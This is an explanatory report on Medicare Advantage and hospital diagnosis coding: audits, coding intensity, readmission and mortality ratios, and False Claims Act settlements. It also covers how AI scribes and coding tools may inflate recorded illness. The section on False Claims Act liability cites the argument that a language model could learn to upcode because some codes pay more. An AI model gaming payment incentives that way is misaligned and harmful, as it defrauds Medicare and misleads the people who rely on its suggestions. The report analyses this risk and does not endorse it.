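The 14.7 million HCCs that came only from a chart review or only from a health risk assessment are more suspicious. A plan may record obesity in someone who needed no treatment for it that year, but a current diagnosis of heart failure is harder to explain if no doctor or hospital treated the patient for it all year. Either the diagnosis is wrong or out of date, or the patient went without care. In both cases, the plan did not have the treatment costs that the payment is supposed to cover.

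### The inspector general's audits

The inspector general also checks individual codes against members' medical records. In September 2026, the office reported that two plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, had together been overpaid by almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

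HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* describes an earlier audit of a HumanaChoice contract, in which auditors drew their sample from nine groups of high-risk diagnoses. The sample contained 270 enrollee-years from 2016 and 2017, each covering one member for one year. Becker's *Humana Medicare Advantage plan received $34.4M in overpayments* reports that medical records did not support the diagnosis in 207 of the 270, or 77%. ICD10monitor's *Pulling Back the Curtain* describes another audit, of ten high-risk groups, in which 252 of 300 enrollee-years, or 84%, lacked support.

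These rates are high partly because the auditors look where they expect to find errors. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025), on a Humana plan in Louisiana, says this series of audits covers diagnoses at higher risk of miscoding. In a review of acute stroke codes from 2021, OIG picked 97 members whose stroke appeared on a doctor's record but on no hospital record that year. All 97 codes were unsupported, according to LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M*. Someone having a stroke normally goes to a hospital, so many of these codes probably recorded an old stroke as new.

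An audit like this provides little information about a plan's other codes. Suppose a plan submits 100,000 diagnoses, of which 2,000 fall into high-risk groups and 77% of those are wrong. The plan's overall error rate is 6.4% if 5% of the other 98,000 are wrong, and 21% if 20% of them are. Auditors who checked only the high-risk groups would find an error rate of 77% in both cases. To estimate the overall rate, they would need a random sample of all the plan's codes.

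The audits also don't show how much of the coding gap comes from false diagnoses. Doctors in traditional Medicare may make the same mistake with old strokes. If they do, MedPAC explains, the unsupported codes add nothing to the difference between the programs. A code that the record fully supports can also widen the gap. MedPAC says the overlap between unsupported codes and the coding gap is unknown.

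A diagnosis that auditors find unsupported may still be true, because a patient may have an illness that the record fails to document. Plans also dispute the auditors' methods, and WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) notes that pending lawsuits will affect whether CMS can extrapolate from a sample to a whole contract. Still, the audits are direct evidence of bad codes, since undercoding in traditional Medicare can't explain why a plan reported an acute stroke that the member's records don't support.

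### What carries over to AI tools

When the inspector general examined plans' chart reviews in 2019, the reviews almost always added diagnoses rather than removing them. AI therefore did not create this one-sided search, but it makes each search cheaper. Plans have adapted to new rules before. Uncorrected coding intensity was about 4% in 2019, a year after the 5.9% cut took full effect, and had reached 10% by 2022. Correa and Patil report that companies now sell AI tools and training designed for V28. The 2027 exclusion gives plans a similar reason to buy software that can match a diagnosis to a visit.

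Codes from an ambient scribe may be more accurate than codes from a chart review, because the doctor can ask about a suspected condition or test for it before accepting the diagnosis. But the 2027 exclusion would not affect the scribe's codes, because they are linked to a visit from the start.

The scribe's contribution will also be harder to measure. MedPAC could attribute $24 billion to chart reviews because plans report them as separate records. A diagnosis that a scribe suggests normally reaches the plan on an ordinary claim, where it looks like any other diagnosis the doctor made.

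Scribes could also change coding in traditional Medicare, the comparison group. A doctor who uses one will probably use it for patients in both programs. If it raised risk scores by 5% in each, MedPAC's measure of coding intensity would stay the same even though both sets of records showed more illness. If scribes raised scores only in traditional Medicare, the gap would shrink even if no plan had removed a doubtful code.

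## Whether coding has changed hospitals' mortality and readmission results

Researchers can tell whether coding has changed a hospital's ratio of observed to expected outcomes by tracking the two separately. The largest test of this kind in the US came from a change to a billing form.

### The longer claim form of 2011

In January 2011, the maximum number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could list on a Medicare inpatient claim rose from nine to 24. Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) measured the effect across 48 million hospital stays in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*. They fitted one trend to the stays before January 1, 2011 and another to the stays after it, then measured the gap between the two on that date. The average number of condition categories (broad groups of related diagnoses) per stay jumped by 18.4%,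 from 1.89 to about 2.24, which is too large an overnight increase to be explained by sicker patients.

The new form's immediate effect accounts for only about a third of the longer rise, from an average of 1.70 categories per stay in 2008 to 2.67 in 2015. Aging doesn't explain the rest, because the average patient was 78.5 years old in 2008 and 78.4 in 2014. Hospitals may have taken time to use the new fields, or they may have been admitting sicker patients of the same age.

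The new form came into use just as Medicare began trying to reduce readmissions. Congress created the readmission penalties in March 2010, and CMS first applied them in October 2012. Risk-adjusted readmission rates fell fastest between those dates, and earlier studies attributed the decline to the penalty program.

Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, reexamined 7 million admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. They calculated each patient's predicted risk twice, once using every diagnosis on the previous year's claims and once using only the first nine on each claim. After the law passed, the decline in readmissions sped up by 1.04 percentage points per year with all the codes, but by only 0.54 points with the first nine. The extra codes therefore produced 48% of the apparent improvement.

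This method assumes that the first nine codes on a long claim are roughly the ones a hospital would have listed if limited to nine. Ody and colleagues found that hospitals placed the diagnoses that most increased predicted risk near the top of the list both before and after the change, which supports the assumption.

A better-known estimate, from Ibrahim and colleagues (2018), is that coding changes produced 63% of the fall in readmissions, according to Advisory Board (2019), a health care research firm. But Ibrahim's team measured the rise in patients' risk scores, and acknowledged that either sicker patients or fuller coding could have caused it. The 63% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of coding. The 48% estimate covers only codes beyond the ninth, so it would leave out fuller use of the first nine.

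Readmissions also fell for reasons other than coding. In the 30 months before the penalties began, the rate dropped 1.35 percentage points more than the earlier trend predicted, even counting only nine diagnosis codes per claim. But it fell by a similar proportion for conditions the program didn't cover and at exempt small rural hospitals. Ody and colleagues conclude that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had found.

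Little of this looks like deliberate gaming. The program's risk scores leave out many diagnoses that appear only on the claim for the admission, so to game them a hospital would have had to inflate the records of its patients' earlier care. A technical change to a form made a national policy look about twice as effective as it was.

The effect on individual hospitals' penalties is less clear. If coding had risen equally everywhere, penalties would have stayed roughly the same. But Sukul and colleagues found that larger hospitals added more condition categories than smaller ones, both in number and as a percentage. Some large hospitals may therefore have gained an advantage over small ones without preventing any readmissions.

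Risk-adjusted readmission rates kept falling after 2014, and MedPAC has called coding's share of the decline a "key question". It suggests that providers may have coded more fully over time in response to quality and cost incentives. The unadjusted rate in the data from Sukul and colleagues also fell, by one to two percentage points between 2008 and 2014, and coding can't explain that drop. Hospitals might have achieved some of it by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them under observation, since neither counts as a readmission.

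### Electronic records and the penalized conditions

Software has raised recorded illness before. Starting in 2011, the federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records. Sukul and colleagues compared stays before and after each hospital qualified for the money. For heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the number of condition categories rose by 0.195 per stay, or about 8% of the level just before the form changed. For all other diagnoses, it fell by 0.016 per stay.

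The readmission program initially penalized hospitals only for those three conditions. The average payment weight of the same stays fell slightly, so hospitals don't seem to have added the diagnoses to reach higher-paying categories. They may have used the new systems to make patients at risk of a penalized readmission look sicker.

A more innocent explanation is that patients with heart failure tend to have many chronic illnesses, and an electronic record makes it easy to carry an old diagnosis into a new note. The readmission model also makes limited use of codes from the current stay, which weakens the case for gaming, though those codes can count if the patient is admitted again within a year.

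### Moving patients out of a measure

A hospital can also change its results by changing which patients a measure includes. For a patient with both pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the hospital might record either as the main diagnosis. Sjoding and colleagues (2015) simulated how recoding pneumonia patients in ways the rules allowed would affect hospital rankings.

Suppose a hospital has 100 pneumonia patients, of whom 15 die, and a risk model also gives 15 expected deaths. Twenty of the patients also have sepsis. The model gives six expected deaths among them, but eight die because they are sicker than their codes indicate. If the hospital codes sepsis as their main diagnosis, they leave the pneumonia measure, which then has seven deaths and nine expected. The ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from 1.00 to 0.78, even though the same 15 patients died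 and every diagnosis is still correct.

National figures are consistent with some recoding of pneumonia as sepsis. In the data from Sukul and colleagues, Medicare stays for pneumonia fell by 20% between 2008 and 2014, while stays for sepsis rose by 80% and stays overall fell by 12%. Recoded pneumonia can explain only part of the rise in sepsis, because the number of sepsis stays rose by nearly three times as much as the number of pneumonia stays fell. Doctors were probably also getting better at recognizing sepsis.

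CMS has since narrowed this route. HFMA reports that the pneumonia readmission measure now includes some sepsis admissions and that the new sepsis measure will cover the others. But the sepsis measure creates a similar problem, because hospitals differ in how readily they diagnose sepsis. A hospital that diagnoses it in milder cases will have more patients in the measure who were unlikely to be readmitted, and the model's severity adjustments may not fully remove that advantage.

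Commenters asked CMS to wait for a national definition of sepsis, but CMS answered that its measures didn't need complete uniformity. The first penalties will depend on admissions from July 2026 to June 2028, so hospitals are already recording the diagnoses that will determine them.

### Expected deaths in England

England's hospital mortality ratio counted palliative care as a risk factor, so hospitals that used the palliative-care code more often had more expected deaths. For example, if the code raises a patient's predicted risk of death from 20% to 60%, adding it to 50 such patients' records adds 20 expected deaths.

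Palliative care is harder to adjust for than an illness because hospital staff partly decide who receives it. If a patient is admitted with incurable cancer for comfort care, counting the death against the hospital would be unfair. But staff may also turn to comfort care after a patient with a treatable illness has deteriorated, and adjusting for the palliative care code can then excuse the hospital for a death that better care would have prevented.

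Coding can also make a hospital look worse, as it may have at the English trust that Mohammed and Stevens studied. The trust's observed deaths were steady while its mortality ratio rose, so anyone who saw only the ratio could have concluded that care was getting worse.

The same ratio for England as a whole fell by 42%, from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* compares this with a simpler ratio for emergency admissions, adjusted only for age, sex and diagnosis, which fell by 21% between 2004/5 and 2008/9. If the 42% fall was steady, it was also about 21% every four years. If "diagnosis" here means only the main diagnosis, fuller coding of other illnesses or palliative care can't have caused the fall in the simpler ratio. Coding may therefore explain less of the national improvement than of changes at single hospitals. Hospitals could still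 have lowered both ratios by admitting more people who were not very ill.

### A documentation project in Minnesota

The clearest example from a single US hospital is an academic medical center in Minnesota that set out to lower its O/E ratio through better documentation. Overson, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who ran the project, describe it in *Improving the Observed-to-Expected Mortality Ratio with the Combination of Standardized Documentation*.

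They added a tool to the standard template for hospital notes. The tool used fixed rules, not AI, to insert a diagnosis when the patient's data on admission met certain conditions. For example, if a blood test showed low potassium, the tool added "hypokalemia" to the note. Doctors could delete the inserted diagnoses. The tool focused on diagnoses that the hospital's documentation staff knew doctors often left out, including malnutrition, heart failure and anemia from blood loss.

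From November 2021, a committee of coders and clinicians also reviewed the charts of patients who had died in the general medicine and cancer services. The diagnoses it looked for included shock, respiratory failure and documented palliative care. Coders listed other risk factors that could raise the patient's predicted risk, and clinicians checked whether the patient had arrived with any of them. If so, the committee asked the treating doctor to clarify the record. Its findings also helped improve the template.

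Overson and colleagues compared the 13 months before the reviews with the following 21 months. They also compared their hospital with about 118 other academic centers. The first four rows of the table give the medians they report. The last two rows are the median ratio times the median expected death rate, which only approximates observed deaths.

| | Minnesota hospital | Other academic centers |
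|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio before | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| O/E ratio after | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Expected deaths before | 2.26% | 2.85% |
| Expected deaths after | 2.94% | 2.81% |
| Observed deaths before (approximate) | 2.44% | 2.76% |
| Observed deaths after (approximate) | 2.12% | 2.50% |

The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell by a third, from 1.08 to 0.72 (Overson and colleagues give 30%). The rise in expected deaths would have lowered it to 0.83 even if the same share of patients had died. The rest of the fall came from fewer observed deaths.

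Overson and colleagues don't credit the project with the fall in observed deaths, because the hospital was also working to reduce deaths in other ways. Much of that fall would probably have happened anyway, since observed deaths fell by about 13% in Minnesota and about 10% in the comparison group. Expected deaths rose by 30% in Minnesota but barely changed in the comparison group, so almost all of the hospital's improvement relative to its peers came from the rise in expected deaths.

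This was a before-and-after study during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the hospital's patients may have changed too. But a 30% rise in expected deaths, with no similar rise at other academic centers, is hard to attribute to the pandemic. The rise also coincided with the project, although the study can't separate the template's effect from the committee's.

Reviewing deaths is an efficient way to raise the expected number of deaths, because patients who die tend to have a high predicted risk already, and each added code raises it by more than it would for a lower-risk patient. But the mortality reviews generated only 5% of the hospital's documentation queries, and the template also applied to survivors. The hospital's coders noted that the added diagnoses didn't always change the payment, so an insurer watching for higher bills could miss a project like this one.

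### Whether the old results were unfair

Overson and colleagues regard the new figures as more accurate, and the hospital's starting point supports this view. Before the project, its expected death rate was about a fifth below that of peer hospitals. If its patients were as sick as those at peer hospitals, a fair ratio would have been about 0.86 instead of 1.08, and the hospital's notes would have made it look worse than average.

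Hospitals miss some serious illness in their coding. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* compared medical charts with billing codes and found correct codes for only 30.7% of severe sepsis cases, and for 5.5% of those where the chart didn't name sepsis. As in the kidney example, sicker patients were more likely to have the code. Software that prompts doctors to write "sepsis" could therefore correct many records, but the new codes would tend to go to milder cases than those used to set the model's weights.

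The longer claim form also allows a test of whether added codes contain real information. Sukul and colleagues fitted models that predict readmission with and without the condition categories. Including the categories raised the C statistic from 0.609 to 0.647 before 2011 and from 0.604 to 0.651 afterward. Random false codes would have made the categories less useful, so at least some of the added diagnoses must have been real. However, the improvement from including the categories was only 0.009 larger after the change, while recorded illness rose by 18%.

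The Minnesota hospital's final ratio of 0.72 may still be unfair. Its expected death rate ended slightly above that of its peers, which could mean that its patients are sicker or that it now records illness more fully. The hospital's own coders and clinicians decided which diagnoses to add, and they had an explicit goal of getting the ratio below 0.90. An outside reviewer could check those diagnoses against the patients' charts, but those charts wouldn't show how many diagnoses the other hospitals had missed.

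### The link from AI tools to the ratio

The argument that AI is lowering O/E ratios has two steps, each with its own evidence. First, AI tools appear to raise the number of recorded diagnoses, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Second, the Minnesota project shows that added diagnoses can greatly raise expected deaths. A language model could do what the hospital's template did and also find conditions that fixed rules miss, such as confusion that a nurse describes but no doctor diagnoses.

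AI tools that add diagnosis codes don't always raise a hospital's expected mortality. Most studies of AI scribes cover clinic visits rather than hospital stays, and hospital software that searches for higher-paying codes may find ones that have little effect in a mortality model.

Researchers could test the link directly by comparing hospitals that adopt an AI coding tool with hospitals that adopt it later, and by reporting observed and expected deaths separately. If the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell only because expected deaths rose, they would need to check a sample of the added diagnoses, including some from patients who survived.

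### Medicare Advantage patients in hospital measures

Until recently, Medicare based its readmission penalties only on patients in traditional Medicare. Starting with fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, its six readmission measures also include Medicare Advantage patients, according to RISE's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*. The measures now cover two years of admissions instead of three.

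The University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds* says that counting Medicare Advantage patients in the readmission measures won't affect penalties for several years. That conflicts with HFMA's summary, which puts the change in the 2027 program. CMS expects that program to cut payments to 2,832 hospitals. CMS leaves out Medicare Advantage data when it adds up payments for excess readmissions, according to CorroHealth's *Regulatory Bulletins*. Patients in these private plans therefore help determine whether a hospital has too many readmissions, but payments for their care don't directly add to the penalty.

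In July 2027 or soon after, CMS plans to publish five mortality measures that include Medicare Advantage patients, using admissions from July 2024 to June 2026. The same measures will affect hospitals' payments from fiscal year 2032. For that year's payments, CMS will compare admissions from July 2028 to June 2030 with a baseline of July 2024 to June 2026, and hospitals can earn points for improvement. A hospital that starts using a coding tool between the two periods could earn some of those points if its recorded illness rises faster than other hospitals'.

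A good reason to include these patients is that favorable selection into private Medicare Advantage plans leaves traditional Medicare with patients who are sicker than their codes suggest, especially where many people join the private plans. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026), a study of 3,203 hospitals, estimates that the fifth of hospitals with the most Medicare Advantage patients paid on average about $27,000 a year too much in penalties, while the fifth with the fewest paid about $31,000 too little. Correcting this would shift $284 million to $297 million a year between hospitals, more than half of all readmission penalties.

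The estimate assumes that the link between private enrollment and readmissions reflects unrecorded illness rather than differences in care. It adjusts for hospital size, teaching status and local conditions, but hospitals in areas with many private plans could still differ in quality from hospitals elsewhere.

Adding the missing Medicare Advantage patients could create a bias in the other direction. Suppose that 20% of traditional Medicare patients with a certain code are readmitted within 30 days, but only 16% of Medicare Advantage patients with that code are, because the plans also record milder cases. If the two groups are equally large nationally, a model fitted to both predicts 18% for everyone with the code. A hospital where 80% of these patients have Medicare Advantage would have 16.8 readmissions per 100 patients and a ratio of actual to predicted readmissions of 0.93. A hospital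 where 20% do would have 19.2 readmissions per 100 patients and a ratio of 1.07, even if both hospitals gave the same care.

Differences in coding between the two programs could complicate comparisons of hospitals, according to the University of Michigan article. CMS found similar average death rates in the two programs, which is some evidence against a large bias in the mortality measures. But it doesn't establish whether there is a bias in the measures for readmissions, which already carry a penalty.

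## Enforcement over unsupported diagnoses

A hospital doesn't break the law by recording true diagnoses, even if doing so makes it look better than an equally good hospital that records fewer. But a company that knowingly sends Medicare false diagnoses to raise its payments may violate the federal False Claims Act. The Justice Department has used the act against insurers, medical groups and companies that search patient records for missing codes.

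### How the act applies to a diagnosis code

A Medicare Advantage plan can violate the act by knowingly submitting a false diagnosis that raises its payment, or by knowingly keeping money it received for a diagnosis that turned out to be unsupported. In 2024, CMS told the insurer Elevance that a plan must report and return such an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, according to *United States of America v. Anthem, Inc* (2026), the U.S. government's letter to the judge in a pending lawsuit.

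The duty to repay makes it legally risky for a plan to review charts only for diagnoses to add. Even if every diagnosis it adds is true, the plan may be liable for payments it keeps for false diagnoses it ignored. In *Swoben* (2016), a federal appeals court said that plans can't certify their data as accurate if they design reviews "deliberately to avoid identifying erroneously submitted diagnosis codes".

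A diagnosis code can be invalid even if the patient has the illness. The Justice Department's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* explains that Medicare requires a diagnosis to be supported by the record of a face-to-face visit, and that an outpatient diagnosis must have required or affected care at that visit. If a patient has kidney disease and a doctor adds it to the note from a visit about a sprained ankle, the plan may have no right to payment for that diagnosis.

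Defendants who lose can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Ruttinger, a lawyer who writes about coding software, lists this liability among the risks of automated billing. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery.

### What the companies allegedly did

Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million in January 2026. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Many of the diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit. According to the Justice Department, Kaiser also set targets for doctors and facilities, linked bonuses to them, and ignored warnings from its own physicians and compliance office. Some of these patients may well have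 had the conditions, since the government alleged that doctors hadn't considered or addressed them at the visit.

Aetna's case involved both a one-way review and codes that other data in the record contradicted. For payment year 2015, Aetna paid coders to list every condition that members' charts supported. The Justice Department alleges in *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that Aetna used the results to submit additional codes but left in place earlier codes that the same reviews did not support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this allegation accounted for $106.2 million of the March 2026 settlement. The other $11.5 million concerned morbid obesity codes from payment years 2018 to 2023 for members whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with the diagnosis. A former Aetna coding auditor brought that claim.

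Independent Health, an insurer in western New York, set up a subsidiary called DxID to search old records and ask doctors for information that would support more diagnoses. DxID also sold this service to other plans. The government alleged that Independent Health knowingly submitted unsupported diagnoses from 2011 through at least 2017. The December 2024 settlement guarantees $34.5 million, with up to $63.5 million more in contingent payments, according to the Justice Department's *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M*. DxID's chief executive agreed to pay another $2 million. Independent Health must hire an outside organization to review a sample of its members' records every year for five years.

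None of these settlements established liability. Kaiser said its agreement contained "no admission of wrongdoing", according to the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026). KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* reports that neither Independent Health nor DxID's chief executive admitted wrongdoing. The Justice Department describes the claims against Aetna as "allegations only". Aetna refused integrity obligations that the health department's inspector general considered appropriate, according to HHS OIG's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve Allegations*, so it has no agreement like Independent Health's.

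The act also covers anyone who causes someone else to submit a false claim. Two health-assessment companies and the founder of one of them agreed to pay a total of $56.5 million on this basis, according to the Justice Department's *Matrix, HealthFair, and HealthFair Founder Agree to Pay $56.5M*. In August 2026, the Florida medical group Villages Health agreed to pay about $542 million. *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the government said the group had manufactured diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024. Villages Health had disclosed the conduct itself, according to Law360's *Bankrupt Villages Health System Agrees To $541.5M FCA Deal*, so its settlement is stronger evidence of false codes than one with a company that denies the allegations.

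These cases still often involve codes that companies fail to remove. In October 2026, Independence Blue Cross agreed to pay $22.5 million over inaccurate codes it allegedly failed to withdraw, Gleeson (2026) reports in *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M*. The Justice Department's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M* (2026) describes a smaller case that also includes a failure to delete codes.

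### Elevance's flash drives

Elevance's dispute with the government shows how long a plan can keep money for codes it has identified as doubtful. After the *Swoben* decision, the insurer, then called Anthem, began comparing its chart reviews with the codes it had submitted, and found some that the reviews did not support. Instead of deleting them in CMS's electronic systems, it sent CMS the data on flash drives, with seven letters between November 2018 and October 2025. CMS replied with six letters telling it to use the proper systems.

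On February 27, 2026, CMS threatened to sanction Elevance. Elevance wired the government $342 million on May 27, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare Advantage Company Pays $342M to Government in Midst of Billing Probe*. Two days later, CMS said it would not impose sanctions for now but set further deadlines in June and July (Scott, 2026, *Elevance Health, Inc. Corrective Action Progress*). Elevance has estimated its total exposure at $935 million. It is contesting CMS's notice, and the payment did not end the government's lawsuit over diagnosis codes from 2014 to 2018.

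The lawsuit may depend on materiality, meaning whether the false information mattered to the government's decision to pay. Anthem (2026) argues that CMS had never taken back any payment or told Anthem that it disapproved of the chart review practices at issue. It also accuses CMS of issuing the notice to create evidence for the lawsuit. The government denies this and points to CMS's repeated instructions to delete the codes. But CMS gave those instructions in letters replying to Anthem's, which began in late 2018, so they are weaker evidence of how CMS would have reacted during the years the lawsuit covers.

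The $342 million measures overpayment more directly than a settlement does, because Elevance calculated it from estimates for specific codes. It still isn't an error rate, because another medical record might support some of the diagnoses, and the total doesn't show what share of Elevance's codes those diagnoses account for.

### What settlements measure

The cases are good evidence of motive and method. If the allegations are accurate, companies knew what each added diagnosis was worth, paid people to look for more, and left doubtful ones in place. But the size of a settlement is weak evidence of how common false codes are.

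Suppose one plan has received $100 million for false codes and has a 40% chance of losing in court, while another has received $200 million and has a 20% chance. With triple damages, each faces an expected loss of $120 million at trial. Both might settle for that amount, though the second received twice as much for false codes. Settlements also depend on what a plan can afford to pay, as Independent Health's did.

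The defendants are also not a random sample of plans. Whistleblowers brought many of the cases, including those against Kaiser and Independent Health, so a company is more likely to be a defendant if an employee or business partner saw the practice and objected. The inspector general's audits of high-risk diagnoses have a similar limitation.

The Kaiser, Aetna and Independent Health settlements total at most $772 million, for conduct over more than a decade. MedPAC put the cost of coding intensity at $33 billion in 2024 alone. MedPAC's estimate includes accurate codes, and the settlements cover only a few companies, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that most of the extra codes were legitimate or that the government missed most of the fraud.

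In 2025, the government also lost a criminal case over false diagnoses when a former executive of HealthSun, a Florida Medicare Advantage insurer, was acquitted. The acquittal doesn't establish that the diagnoses were correct, because prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

### The inspector general's guidance on AI prompts

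In February 2026, the inspector general published its first compliance guidance specifically for Medicare Advantage since 1999. HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts* (2026) quotes the guidance's examples of fraud and abuse. One is sending queries to doctors through electronic records, "including prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms", in order "to add risk-adjusting diagnoses that patients did not have". Another is "failing to remove diagnosis codes previously submitted to CMS" when a chart review has shown them to be unsupported or invalid.

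The example about AI applies only to prompts that lead doctors to diagnose conditions their patients don't have. It would cover a program that persuades a doctor to diagnose heart failure in someone with a healthy heart, but not one that finds Mr. Smith's obesity, even if that program only suggests adding diagnoses.

The obligation to remove unsupported codes comes from the repayment rule, which applied before HHS OIG issued its *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*. HCC Buddy tells coders that the guidance creates this obligation, but the guidance describes itself as voluntary, and the law firm Frier Levitt notes that it creates no new legal duties. The guidance may still matter in court, because a company that used such prompts after February 2026 would have trouble claiming that nobody had warned it.

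### When a doctor accepts a suggestion

Under the False Claims Act, "knowing" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for whether a claim is true. The Supreme Court said in 2023 that reckless disregard means submitting a claim despite being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false. *Navigating the False Claims Act in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a language model that learned to upcode because some codes pay more could be grounds for a violation even if no human was directly involved. A court would still need to decide which person or company had the required knowledge.

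A doctor who considers a suggested diagnosis, examines the patient and makes an honest mistake has not knowingly submitted a false code. Accepting hundreds of suggestions without reading them is closer to reckless disregard. But the health system may know more than any of its doctors. If 100 doctors accept 200 wrong codes, each has accepted two on average and may have believed both were right. A health system that finds all 200 in an audit and keeps the resulting payments has much less excuse.

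The liability of a health system that never checks its diagnoses is less clear. A court might ask whether it had reason to suspect a problem, such as complaints from coders or records showing that doctors approved each diagnosis within seconds. The software's settings could also matter. If a program can flag both missing and doubtful diagnoses, and a plan switches off the flags for doubtful ones, the government could argue under *Swoben* that the plan designed its review to avoid finding errors. A plan that bought a program unable to flag doubtful diagnoses would have a better defense, though perhaps not a complete one.

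The vendor could also be liable for causing false claims, especially if it knew that many of its suggestions were wrong and kept promoting them for the revenue. It could argue that the doctor made the final decision. The settlements with DxID's chief executive and the health-assessment companies show that the government pursues businesses that supply diagnoses to insurers, but they don't establish how much a doctor's approval protects a software company.

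Proskauer advises providers to audit AI-generated codes regularly against the clinical documentation. These audits would help a company show that it took care, but the company would then know about any errors they found and have to correct them. Software can also leave other evidence. Kaiser's late additions were suspicious partly because of their timing. Prompting doctors during the visit would avoid that delay, but the program's log might show who saw the suggestion and how quickly they accepted it. Ruttinger warns that the government may follow this kind of electronic trail.

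### AI vendors and quality ratios

No False Claims Act case about generative AI, or about a company selling it for coding, appears to have become public by early December 2026. Lawyers writing about the risk cite settlements over older kinds of automation. Ruttinger discusses a $23 million settlement by UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, over an automatic rule for billing emergency visits. Rose (2025) describes a multimillion-dollar settlement over pre-programmed text that an electronic record generated without any input from the treating physician, which is a closer parallel to an AI scribe.

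The lack of AI cases is weak evidence that companies are using the tools properly, because whistleblowers file their suits under seal and the cases move slowly. The first Kaiser suit was filed in 2013 and the Independent Health suit in 2012, and each took about 12 years to settle. A suit over an AI scribe that a clinic bought in 2024 could remain secret for some time. In July 2025, federal officials listed manipulation of electronic health records among six enforcement priorities, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer.

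All of these cases concerned payment, and none involved a hospital's O/E ratio. A false code that lowered a readmission penalty could in principle cost Medicare money. But the government would have to show that the code mattered to the payment, and one code usually has a tiny effect on a penalty. A false code that only improved a hospital's place in a private ranking would be even harder to pursue under the act.

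The closest case may be an open whistleblower suit against Aledade, described in Norwood's *Bombshell ACO Whistleblower Lawsuit Highlights Needs for Accuracy*. Aledade is an accountable care organization, a group that can share in the savings when its patients cost Medicare less than a benchmark. Because that benchmark depends partly on risk scores, extra diagnoses can make ordinary spending look like savings, much as they can make an ordinary death rate look low.

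## How Medicare's record audits work and where they stand in law

In a Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audit, a plan must produce a medical record that supports each diagnosis CMS selects or repay the money it received for that diagnosis. Unlike in a False Claims Act case, the government does not have to prove that the company acted knowingly. CMS has recovered little through these audits. CMS (2025) reports that its last significant recovery came from the audit of payments for 2007.

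### Choosing contracts and members

CMS audits one payment year at a time. Payments for 2020 depend on diagnoses from 2019, and CMS released its methods for auditing those payments on March 20, 2026. It selected 471 contracts between insurers and Medicare.

Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains how CMS chooses members within each contract. CMS uses two predictive models to estimate whose risk scores would fall most in an audit. Members are eligible only if at least one model places them in the top quarter nationally; for 2018 and 2019, the cutoff was the top tenth. CMS then samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 of a contract's eligible members, depending on how many there are.

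This targeting finds more errors per record, but the results don't measure a plan's overall error rate. The same is true of the inspector general's audits of high-risk diagnoses. CMS can validly extrapolate the results of its targeted audits only to the members it could have sampled.

### What counts as support

Each plan receives a list of its sampled members and must find records for their HCCs. For the 2020 audits, the submission period ran from April 13 to August 28, 2026. Plans could ask for an exception if, for example, a natural disaster or major system failure had kept them from getting a record.

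A plan can submit at most two records per HCC, because CMS needs only one valid record to support payment, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes* (2026). The plan chooses which records to submit, so it can pass over weak notes in favor of a good one, but it can also lose payment for a real illness if it chooses badly.

An acceptable record documents a face-to-face visit or a hospital stay during the year that determined the payment. The diagnosis must come from a physician or another type of clinician whose diagnoses CMS accepts for risk adjustment, and that clinician must have signed the note. Even an abnormal laboratory report isn't enough by itself, because it contains no clinician's diagnosis.

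A certified coder then reads the record and decides which diagnosis codes it supports under the official coding rules. If any of those codes belongs to the HCC under audit, the plan keeps the payment. The coder checks what the clinician documented and does not examine the patient or make a new diagnosis. CMS said in January 2026 that it still planned to acquire AI to help its coders, but that humans would make any coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

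If neither record supports the HCC, CMS recalculates the member's risk score without it. Mr. Smith's plan, for example, would lose the $1,968 it received for his obesity code.

### From a sample to a repayment

For many years, CMS recovered only the overpayments it found for sampled members. In 2010, it proposed extrapolation, which applies the error rate in the sample to a much larger group.

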